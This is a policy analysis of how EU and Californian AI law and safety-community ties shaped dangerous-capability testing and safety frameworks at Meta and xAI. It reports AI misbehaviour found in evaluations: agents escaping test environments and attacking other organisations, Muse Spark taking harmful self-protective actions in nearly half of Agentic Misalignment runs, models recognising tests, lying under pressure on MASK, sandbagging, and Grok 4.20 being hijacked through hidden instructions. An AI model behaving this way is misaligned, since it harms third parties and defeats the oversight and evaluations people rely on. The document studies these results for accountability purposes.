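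So if Meta or xAI tests more because of these laws, the safety community deserves part of the credit, even if nobody from that community persuaded either company. The law's influence is separate from the community's only at the last step, when a company decides whether to test. The Code also makes imitation a legal duty. It defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to manage systemic risk, and it often requires signatories to do better than that. The leading developers can therefore raise the legal standard for other developers by improving their own tests.

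### Enforcement so far

For the first year the AI Office could not demand access to a model. It could only hold what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. A developer's strong ties to the safety community did not guarantee that it would cooperate with the office. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new cyber model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic, which has such ties, had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model.

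In late August 2026, within a month of getting its new powers, the Commission used them to demand information from leading developers, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. It sent two sets of questions, one on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that wrong or misleading answers can lead to fines, and that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are not enough.

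Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions. Her figures fit better with the total of more than 30 that the Commission confirmed in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). She also said that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but not which questions they received. The safety questions came with guidance on how outside evaluation should work.

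Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

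Those incidents raise the legal question of whether the Act applies to testing before release. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court may eventually have to decide the question.

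The Commission's capacity to check what companies tell it is also in doubt. The safety chapter's drafters wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain later found the planned staffing and budget inadequate, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In November 2026 Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders, urging them to follow the August questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The groups warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has publicly pressed only OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, and both have strong ties to the safety community. It has not yet publicly challenged Meta, xAI or Mistral over their tests in a comparable way.

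## Meta: from early uplift studies to a full preparedness report

Meta tested its models for dangerous capabilities before it had a safety framework and before any law required one. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that competed with the best closed ones, together with results from two uplift studies. Few developers had published an uplift study by then. Meta disclosed much less about its next flagship model, Llama 4, in 2025. In 2026 it published a safety report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark, a closed model.

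### The uplift studies of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3.1 405B made people better at hacking. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models. Each person first attacked a practice target using only the internet, then attacked a different target of similar difficulty using both the internet and the model. Meta compared how many phases of each attack they completed.

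The model gave no statistically significant uplift, though novices benefited slightly. Wan and colleagues warned that success rates varied so much between participants that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone used the model second, after about an hour of practice, but this order would make the model look more helpful than it was, so it can't explain why the study found so little uplift.

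Meta's second study covered chemical and biological weapons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts graded the plans, and teams with the model did not score significantly better. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

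Meta's result was typical for the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early biological uplift studies, found that every study that used internet access as its comparison reported a non-significant increase in risk. One of these studies, by the American research institute RAND, had 45 participants.

But *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a later RAND paper, came to a more worrying conclusion about models of the same generation. It describes conversations in which three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate technical instructions. It also argues that many safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. RAND's and Meta's findings could both be correct, because each study has a limitation. RAND's conversations had no control group, so they can't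 show how much a model adds to an internet search. Meta's study had a control group but measured written plans, so it could have missed help that only matters in a laboratory.

Wan and colleagues also tested what Llama 3.1 405B could do on its own. It made little progress on a simulated ransomware attack, failing to exploit weaknesses effectively or keep access to the target machine. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23 per cent at exploiting flaws in small programs, which are much simpler than real software. In a phishing simulation, human graders gave a version of Llama without safety training 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo.

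These studies are the strongest early evidence that a developer with weak ties to the AI safety community would test seriously, though Meta was under some outside pressure. It had signed the White House commitments a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues cited them, along with British and American government guidance, to explain which risks they chose to test. But the commitments did not include running uplift studies, which cost far more than testing a model on a set of exam questions.

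### The first framework and Llama 4

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025 and tied it explicitly to the Seoul commitments (Meta, 2025). The framework covered only cyber risks and chemical and biological risks, and listed three catastrophic outcomes for each. One cyber outcome was a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. For each outcome, Meta described one or more "threat scenarios", which are steps that might be enough to bring it about.

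The framework had three risk levels. At "moderate", a model gave no significant uplift towards a threat scenario, and Meta could release it. At "high", it gave significant uplift but not enough to carry out a scenario, and Meta would not release it without first reducing the risk. At "critical", the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way that Meta could not prevent, and Meta would stop developing it.

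Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model, so two equally dangerous models from competing companies could both fall short of "critical".

The framework also let Meta move the threshold after a model had crossed it. If a model seemed to enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and reassess the model, possibly lowering its rating to "high". This has some logic, since each scenario covers only part of an attack, and completing one part doesn't prove that the rest is possible. But Meta would be changing its own rules while waiting to release a product.

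Meta's framework did not cover loss of control. It mentioned deception only as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only as a way to make a model more capable. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". By contrast, the first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered autonomy.

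Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its model card described expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons, and tests of whether the model could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit software flaws. Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. Although Meta had published a framework by then, the card gave no scores for any of these tests and reported nothing comparable to the 2024 uplift studies.

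Meta published some scores for Llama 4 a year later, as comparisons in its reports on newer models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The test only came out in 2025, so Meta may not have been able to run it before releasing the model. Still, anyone could already download the model by the time Meta published its score.

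### What changed in the 2026 framework

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version on 8 April, alongside the company's tests of Muse Spark. The table compares the two versions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
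| "High" means | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario once deployed |
| Response to "high" | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| "Critical" means | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and safeguards can't prevent it | The same on deployment, or could "substantially contribute" during further development |
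| Response to "critical" | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more dangerous than Meta's existing models, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Public reporting | Research papers and model cards | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

The most important change is probably to the threshold, which is now whether a model contributes substantially to a catastrophe, meaning that it is a material factor even if the attacker had alternatives. Meta also changed the baseline. The first framework counted an outcome only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, which could include other AI models. Under the second, Meta compares a model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so it can no longer call a model safe just because a competitor has already released an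 equally dangerous one.

Meta's new commitment on stopping development is similar to the old one, though it sounds weaker. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing a critical model if it could not reduce the risk. In 2026 it promised to continue only if it had safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Both promises require Meta to stop if no such safeguards exist. However, the words "stop" and "pause" are gone, and the new framework's summary table allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer. Meta also dropped the procedure for adding a new scenario and assessing the model again.

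The criteria for some cyber outcomes became easier to meet. In 2025, the first outcome required a model to break into a fully patched network that followed best security practices. In 2026, the network need only have typical security, although the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also set a numerical threshold for its first round of cyber tests. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with up to ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and blocks the planned deployment until it has tested the model on harder challenges.

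Meta set loss-of-control thresholds for losing the ability to assess a model before deployment and for losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. It first checks for warning signs, such as whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a person two hours, deliberately underperform on a test, or pursue a hidden task alongside its assigned one. If it finds any, it runs harder tests. But Meta still lists models copying themselves or stealing their own parameters as risks that need more research.

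### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, concluded that the model probably posed a "high" chemical and biological weapons risk before safeguards. Meta released the model after judging that refusals, monitoring and measures against persistent misuse had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The 2024 studies had found no significant uplift, so this was the first of these assessments in which Meta's own tests led it to require safeguards against a catastrophic danger.

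Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average and about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for weapons, it got 88.4 per cent of the biology questions right. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of that, so the test is no longer much help in judging which model is more dangerous. In computer-based biology tasks, Muse Spark nearly always designed DNA fragments that would fit together properly, but on average it did worse than both competitors on tasks that required specialised biological software.

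To get closer to real attacks, Meta and Faculty, a British AI company, wrote 44 tasks that would normally be obstacles for an attacker. Fifteen were about chemical weapons, 16 about biological weapons, and 13 about the practical side of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta ran the tasks on an isolated computing cluster, without tools, using a version of Muse Spark trained only to be helpful. This version still refused some requests, so Meta also used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Meta counted an answer as at least possibly enabling if the answer earned half the available points.

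| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Operational | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The change of baseline matters because an attacker could already download an open-weight model that did about as well as Muse Spark. Under the old definition, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark made nothing new possible, but under the new one, it had to take the results seriously anyway.

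The figures in both columns are quite uncertain. The best open-weight model also graded the answers, and experts disagreed about which mistakes would make a plan fail. Meta called the scores a lower bound because the models had no internet access or other tools. Its list of chemical and biological tests includes no trial with human participants, so in this respect the 2026 assessment did less than the 2024 one. Meta treated the model as "high" risk without such a trial, which is more cautious than waiting for proof of uplift.

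Muse Spark's cyber abilities were weaker. On *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, it solved 65.4 per cent on the first attempt. Anthropic had reported 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, on 37 of the challenges. In a test with more realistic attack scenarios, Muse Spark solved none of the ten. Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower", which seems reasonable given those results.

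The loss-of-control results were more mixed. Muse Spark scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on machine learning engineering, so it was unlikely to speed up AI research dramatically. Meta found that the model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task, and found little evidence that it deliberately underperformed on dangerous capability tests. But the outside tester Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had studied, which makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

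Muse Spark also took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of runs on Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether a model will do harm to protect itself or its goals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's new framework gives 50 per cent as an example of the highest rate it would accept on this test once a model reaches certain levels of ability. The framework is dated one day before Meta announced its findings on Muse Spark, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before it knew the score.

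Meta also left the final decision on which risk level applied to two of its own executives, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer also leads the organisation that built the model. Before the full assessment was complete, Meta gave early versions to a small share of its users, after preliminary tests and with chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

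### Later Muse Spark releases

Meta has published further reports as the model and its uses changed. In June, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covered a version that uses several agents and more computing time to answer hard questions. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covered an update that outside developers could build into their own software.

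| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Cybench, first attempt | 65.4% | Not retested | 92.9% |
| Realistic attack scenarios | 0.0% | Not retested | 0.5% |
| Chemical and biological rating before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | "High" not ruled out |

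For Contemplating, Meta ran only the tests that it expected longer reasoning to affect. It assumed that Contemplating was as capable of carrying out cyberattacks as Muse Spark, because users could reach it only through a chat window without the necessary tools. Meta also argued that, for the same amount of computation, Contemplating would not help much with hacking even if users had the tools. Both arguments are plausible, but the cyber rating for Contemplating came mostly from argument and older results.

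Muse Spark 1.1 needed a fuller assessment because developers could connect it to their own tools. Its *Cybench* score rose by 27.5 percentage points in about three months, and Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards. The model solved almost none of the realistic attack scenarios, while GPT-5.5 scored 26.0 per cent. Meta still gave it the higher rating, which suggests the company was willing to act before its model could carry out a complete attack. The model's rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment evaluation fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent.

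Small differences between these reports don't mean much. Muse Spark's average score on Meta's biological software tasks, for instance, was 46.2 in the April report but 39.2 in the July one. The jump on *Cybench* is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

### Why Meta's testing grew

Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta's models became more capable, the company stopped releasing its flagship model openly, two laws took effect, and new people took over its AI work. All four changes happened within a year, so timing alone can't show which mattered most.

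The change is partly due to Meta's models becoming more capable. A model that fails simple hacking challenges doesn't need harder ones, and the framework only requires them above a certain score. Muse Spark also scored almost twice as high as Llama 4 Maverick on the virology test. But capability doesn't explain why Meta published so little about Llama 4, which was more capable than the Llama 3 models Meta had tested in two uplift studies.

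The closed release made it easier for Meta to admit that Muse Spark was dangerous, because Meta could rate a closed model "high" and still release it behind safeguards. That would be much harder with an open-weight model, because the framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain it. Meta left such attacks out of its Muse Spark assessment because users did not have the parameters. However, Meta ran its 2024 studies on models it was about to release openly, so it does not test only when a bad result would be easy to manage.

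The wording of the 2026 framework is the best evidence of the influence of law. The framework covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, close to the threshold in California's SB 53. Meta promises employees a way to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase also used in SB 53's whistleblower rules. It also promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as SB 53 requires.

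The framework borrows from the EU Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign. Meta will update it at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or the company's own compliance "has been materially undermined". The Code uses nearly the same words. Meta still has to satisfy the AI Act, so copying the Code's procedures may be an easy way to show that its own are adequate. However, Meta has no thresholds for harmful manipulation or nuclear risks, both of which the Code requires signatories to assess.

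Legal requirements explain less about the depth of the testing. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act required Meta to publish a long report that covers the model's personality and compares its scores with those of competitors. Meta also kept its old framework for three months after SB 53 took effect and replaced it only when Muse Spark was ready, so the launch probably influenced the timing more than the legal deadline did.

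New staff are the most likely explanation for what Meta's tests contain. Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, and Summer Yue and Nathaniel Li, the two employees named as contacts on the Muse Spark reports, had all co-written WMDP with researchers from the Center for AI Safety. Meta's reports use both WMDP and the virology test that the centre helped create. The safety community seems to have persuaded Meta through these staff, although a company that wanted to comply with the law would also have had good reason to hire such people.

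The Llama 3 studies don't fit any of these explanations well. Meta ran them before it hired this team, before either law applied to it, and for models that it planned to give away. They show that a company with weak ties to the safety community could do demanding tests when it chose to. But Meta did not publish results consistently, and it released Llama 4 only nine months later with no published scores from such tests.

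## xAI: from no framework to one written for regulators

Meta ran uplift studies before it had a safety framework, whereas xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and its first results from dangerous capability tests that August. It has since replaced the framework three times. The June 2026 version takes its list of risks from the EU's Code of Practice and drops all the numerical limits xAI set in 2025.

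### A draft with blanks for thresholds

xAI published no policy on severe risks for almost two years after its founding in March 2023. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* appeared just before the Seoul deadline. The draft covered loss of control and malicious use, mainly for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It listed benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for both risks, but had "X%" and an example in brackets instead of actual thresholds. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

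The table compares those examples with scores xAI later published for Grok 4 in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Benchmark | Example threshold in the draft | Grok 4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory procedures) | 50% | 76% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory procedures) | 20% | 47% |
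| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP, cyber questions | 50% | 79% |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | Under 50% | 43% |

Grok 4 exceeded every example threshold except the last. That doesn't prove it would have failed, because xAI seems to have meant the thresholds to apply to scores with safeguards switched on. The draft called safeguards adequate only if Grok's performance stayed within the thresholds, and it noted that GPT-4 already scored 82.2 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. A highly capable model could meet the limits by refusing most questions. xAI removed safeguards for the dangerous capability tests in the table. Even so, safeguards would have had to cut Grok 4's score by three-quarters to meet the virology threshold.

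The draft also applied only to models "not currently in development". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version that followed in December, lists Grok 3 and Grok 4 as having started training around September 2024, before the draft. The first listed model to start training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and xAI replaced the draft before releasing that model. So while the draft was xAI's current policy, it covered none of the models xAI released.

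xAI also posted a second copy of the draft, with an added exception for dangerous information that anyone can easily find online. The three months ended in May 2025 without an update.

### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in the company's catalogue of models. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had no system card, despite Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Simon Willison, a software developer, made the same complaint on his blog. He had just been trying to work out which of xAI's instructions to Grok had led it to produce racist and Nazi material, and he thought such mistakes would put developers off building on the model.

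Microsoft ran its own tests before offering Grok 4 to customers. It found the model less aligned than the others it had evaluated for the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The tests mostly measured refusals and harmful content, so they provide little evidence about how much Grok 4 could help a capable attacker.

xAI published its first model card with safety results on 20 August, six weeks after the release. In it, xAI called Grok 4's biology capabilities its "area of highest concern". The model scored 60 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test through xAI's developer interface and 71 per cent in the consumer version, both far above the expert average. xAI responded with filters that block requests about critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. It did no tests for radiological or nuclear weapons, arguing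 that governments restrict the relevant information and materials.

The card describes Grok 4 as it was in August, after xAI had added safety instructions to the system prompt (text that the model receives before every conversation). With those instructions, Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful requests in xAI's test set. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, wrote that the model had no meaningful guardrails at its July release, and that it still answered a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent about a week after the card came out. It later refused. The nerve agent answer suggests that xAI's test set was easier than what real users might try, though one answer can't disprove an average over thousands of requests.

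Stein-Perlman also noticed that the first version of the card credited Britain's AI Security Institute with testing Grok 4's hacking ability. Within two days, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the claim that "third-party testing" placed the model below a human professional.

### Two limits in the August framework

On the same day as the card, xAI published the final version of its framework, more than three months late. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two firm thresholds. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and lied on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK. The company planned to add more thresholds later.

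Other parts became weaker. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, and would shut down a system that made one materially more likely. In the August framework, it "may" do either. xAI had also promised in the draft to have external red teams test Grok's safeguards, but in August it said only that it may show such teams unredacted documents. It removed all the example thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One part of the policy became more concrete, as xAI worked with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, RAND and others to list five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its filters should block.

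Dropping the capability thresholds made some sense for biology. A company that assumes its model is dangerous and relies on safeguards mainly needs to know how well those safeguards work. But for cyberattacks, xAI relied only on the model's general training to refuse crimes, because outside testers had found the model weaker than a professional. The framework set no score at which xAI would change that judgement.

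### The dispute over the MASK limit

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model about the same fact without the pressure. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer to the tourist explicitly contradicts that belief, the answer counts as a lie. xAI explained that the dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the total number of questions.

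Evasions, refusals and questions on which the model has no fixed belief also lower the rate, so a rate below one half doesn't mean the model is honest more than half the time. Stein-Perlman gave the example of Grok 2, which lied on 63 per cent of the questions, was honest on 14 per cent and did something else on the remaining 23 per cent.

His main objection was that MASK measures the wrong thing. The questions mostly test whether a model will put helpfulness before honesty when its instructions favour a certain answer. The catastrophic case is a model with its own goals that behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model could get a perfect score, because it would have good reason to be honest in a test. Stein-Perlman added that a model can be honest and still have bad goals, and that training a model to score well on MASK would make the score less informative. He thought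 50 per cent would be far too high even if the test were relevant. xAI conceded part of this in the framework, writing that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

These objections seem right about misalignment, but outsiders can check a crude number, which they can't do with a vaguer promise. They could check this one after six days, when xAI released a coding model on 26 August with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The company gave two reasons for thinking the release safe: the model was less capable than Grok 4, and few people would use it as a general assistant. But the limit had no exception for coding models, and it is odd to exempt a model that edits files and runs commands from a test for loss of control. xAI could have cited a clause in its framework that lets the benefits of a release outweigh the risk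 shown by one benchmark, but the card mentions neither the clause nor the limit.

The next release exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports that the model lied on 47 per cent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63 per cent when it did not. Adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21 and 54 per cent. xAI reported that the deployed system prompt did not include such an instruction, although it said in its framework that it used system prompts to tell its models not to deceive. xAI advised developers who cared about truthfulness to add the instruction themselves.

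The limit made both breaches visible, but it didn't stop either release.

### From California's definition to Europe's four risks

xAI published its next framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI declared that the framework complied with the Californian law and replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the one in the statute. It also added periodic audits and a review of catastrophic risks before extensive use of a model inside the company. Most of the rest came straight from the August text. In the description of BioLP-bench, a footnote and a page number from the older document even sit in the middle of a sentence.

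xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, was a much more thorough rewrite. It covers the same four risks as the EU Code and credits the Code for the terminology. The table compares the versions, treating the two copies of the draft as one.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use, loss of control | Same as the draft | Same, including California's definition of catastrophic risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
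| Benchmarks named | Virology test, WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, Cybench, MASK; tests of a model's values | Virology test, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench, MASK, sycophancy | Same as August | None |
| Numerical limits | Examples only | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; lies on under 1 in 2 MASK questions | Same as August | None |
| Condition for release | Scores within thresholds, with exceptions | Both limits, with exceptions | Same as August, with a review of test results | Every systemic risk is "acceptable" |
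| Outside testing | External red teams would test safeguards | Outside review possible, not promised | Same as August | No promise of outside testing |

xAI kept both of its August 2025 numbers in December but replaced them in June with a general rule that it will develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a margin of safety. On paper this is stricter, because it covers development as well as release and drops the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad test result. But xAI doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable. It refers to "risk tiers" for each danger without describing them, although the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller version.

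The June framework's long list of possible test methods, which includes uplift studies and expert red teaming, closely follows the Code's own list. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also takes cyberattacks more seriously than before, accepting that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. The framework no longer includes the passages that named SecureBio, RAND and other outside experts.

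The law may be one reason xAI removed the numbers. Under SB 53, a limit that xAI had exceeded twice without penalty in 2025 became a legal risk in 2026. This is only an inference from the timing. xAI may have agreed with its critics that the MASK limit meant little, although it did not replace the limit with a better number, as it could have done.

### What the Grok model cards report

The cards show more clearly what xAI did. The table shows results on the tests that recur most often. xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) in July.

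| Model | MASK dishonesty | Virology test | WMDP, biology | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 43% | 60% | 87% | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | 28.7% | 72.0% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 47%, or 63% without reasoning | 54.5% | 85.2% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 49%, or 46% without reasoning | 61% | 87% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27%, modified test | 54% | 91% | 53% |
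| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 0.67%, new scoring | 65.5% | 90.9% | Not reported |

Small differences between xAI's scores mean little. The April card gave Grok 4's virology score as 55 per cent, five points lower than the original card did. The fall in dishonesty is also hard to interpret, because for Grok 4.5 xAI stopped counting answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, since a model playing a role isn't necessarily lying, but it means the new figure can't be compared with the old ones. xAI now treats the dishonesty result as a "release indicator", which has no pass mark.

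The November card had the most detail on safeguards. xAI's filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests, within the limit of 1 in 20. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 per cent of the biology requests and 12 per cent of the chemistry requests. The model might still have refused some of those requests, and the framework did not specify whether the limit applied to such attacks. xAI also admitted that its earlier refusal tests had mistakenly used only English prompts, although the first card had described tests in six languages. When tested in all six, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 per cent of harmful requests, whereas earlier models had apparently answered almost none.

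xAI tested Grok 4.20 more widely for loss of control. It used an automated audit, built on a tool from Anthropic, that places the model in detailed scenarios and pushes it towards bad behaviour. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14 per cent of the relevant scenarios, down from 23 per cent for Grok 4. It said that it might be in a test in 9 per cent of all the audit scenarios, and xAI acknowledged that it could have noticed more often without saying so. The company also gave outside evaluators an early version to test for refusals, deception and scheming. It published neither their names nor their results.

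Other results in the April card were worse. Attackers could hijack Grok 4.20 in 33 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material it was working on, up from 2 per cent for Grok 4. It went along with 30 per cent of openly malicious multi-step tasks, up from 14 per cent. xAI nevertheless wrote that its training greatly improved the system's resistance to attack, repeating a sentence from the November card. The December framework still allowed answers to no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, but in the April card xAI says only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests.

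The card for Grok 4.5 came two weeks after the new framework took effect but doesn't follow the framework's four headings. It has no test of harmful manipulation, though every earlier card except the coding model's included a persuasion game. It also doesn't repeat the sabotage audit. xAI did test how well the model could help with AI research, an ability that Google DeepMind's framework treats as a potential danger, but presented the result as a strength of the product.

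xAI called Grok 4.5's dangerous biology knowledge "sub-threshold" without giving a threshold. The model scored 65.5 per cent on the virology test, almost three times the expert average. Muse Spark scored lower, yet Meta rated it a probable "high" risk before safeguards. Both ratings could be reasonable, since Meta also relied on many other tests, but only Meta published enough for an outsider to judge. xAI did report that, with all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused between 96.7 and 97.9 per cent of dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction, which would have met the old limit.

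The cyber results show that refusals can easily be mistaken for inability. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4 per cent with safeguards removed. In the first version of the card, it ranked first, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored zero because it had refused every task. Six days later, xAI revised the comparison with figures from its competitors' own reports, using results without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1 per cent, and Grok 4.5 fell to third behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

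xAI added two more cybersecurity tests and two on biology in the card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, but it has not reported an uplift study for any of the models in the table.

### What moved xAI

Outside deadlines explain the dates of most of the framework versions well. The draft met the Seoul deadline, the December version came two days before SB 53 took effect, and the June version came about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. The August version is harder to explain. It was overdue by xAI's own schedule, followed public criticism of Grok 4, and appeared 18 days after the EU's duties began. Grok 4's model card mentions EU customers, but the model fell under the EU AI Act's grace period for models already on the market.

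The law explains the testing less well. xAI took its largest step in August 2025, when it published a model card after publishing nothing about Grok 4 in July, and the December framework changed definitions more than tests. The audit of Grok 4.20 came after SB 53 took effect, but the law didn't require that method, and xAI left it out of the Grok 4.5 card. The benchmarks came largely from people in or near the AI safety community, including xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks. According to xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company now hires safety researchers and engages with that community. But xAI had had a founder worried about AI risk and an adviser well connected to the safety community since 2023, and it still released Grok 4 without a safety report.

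## Mistral: a signatory that published little

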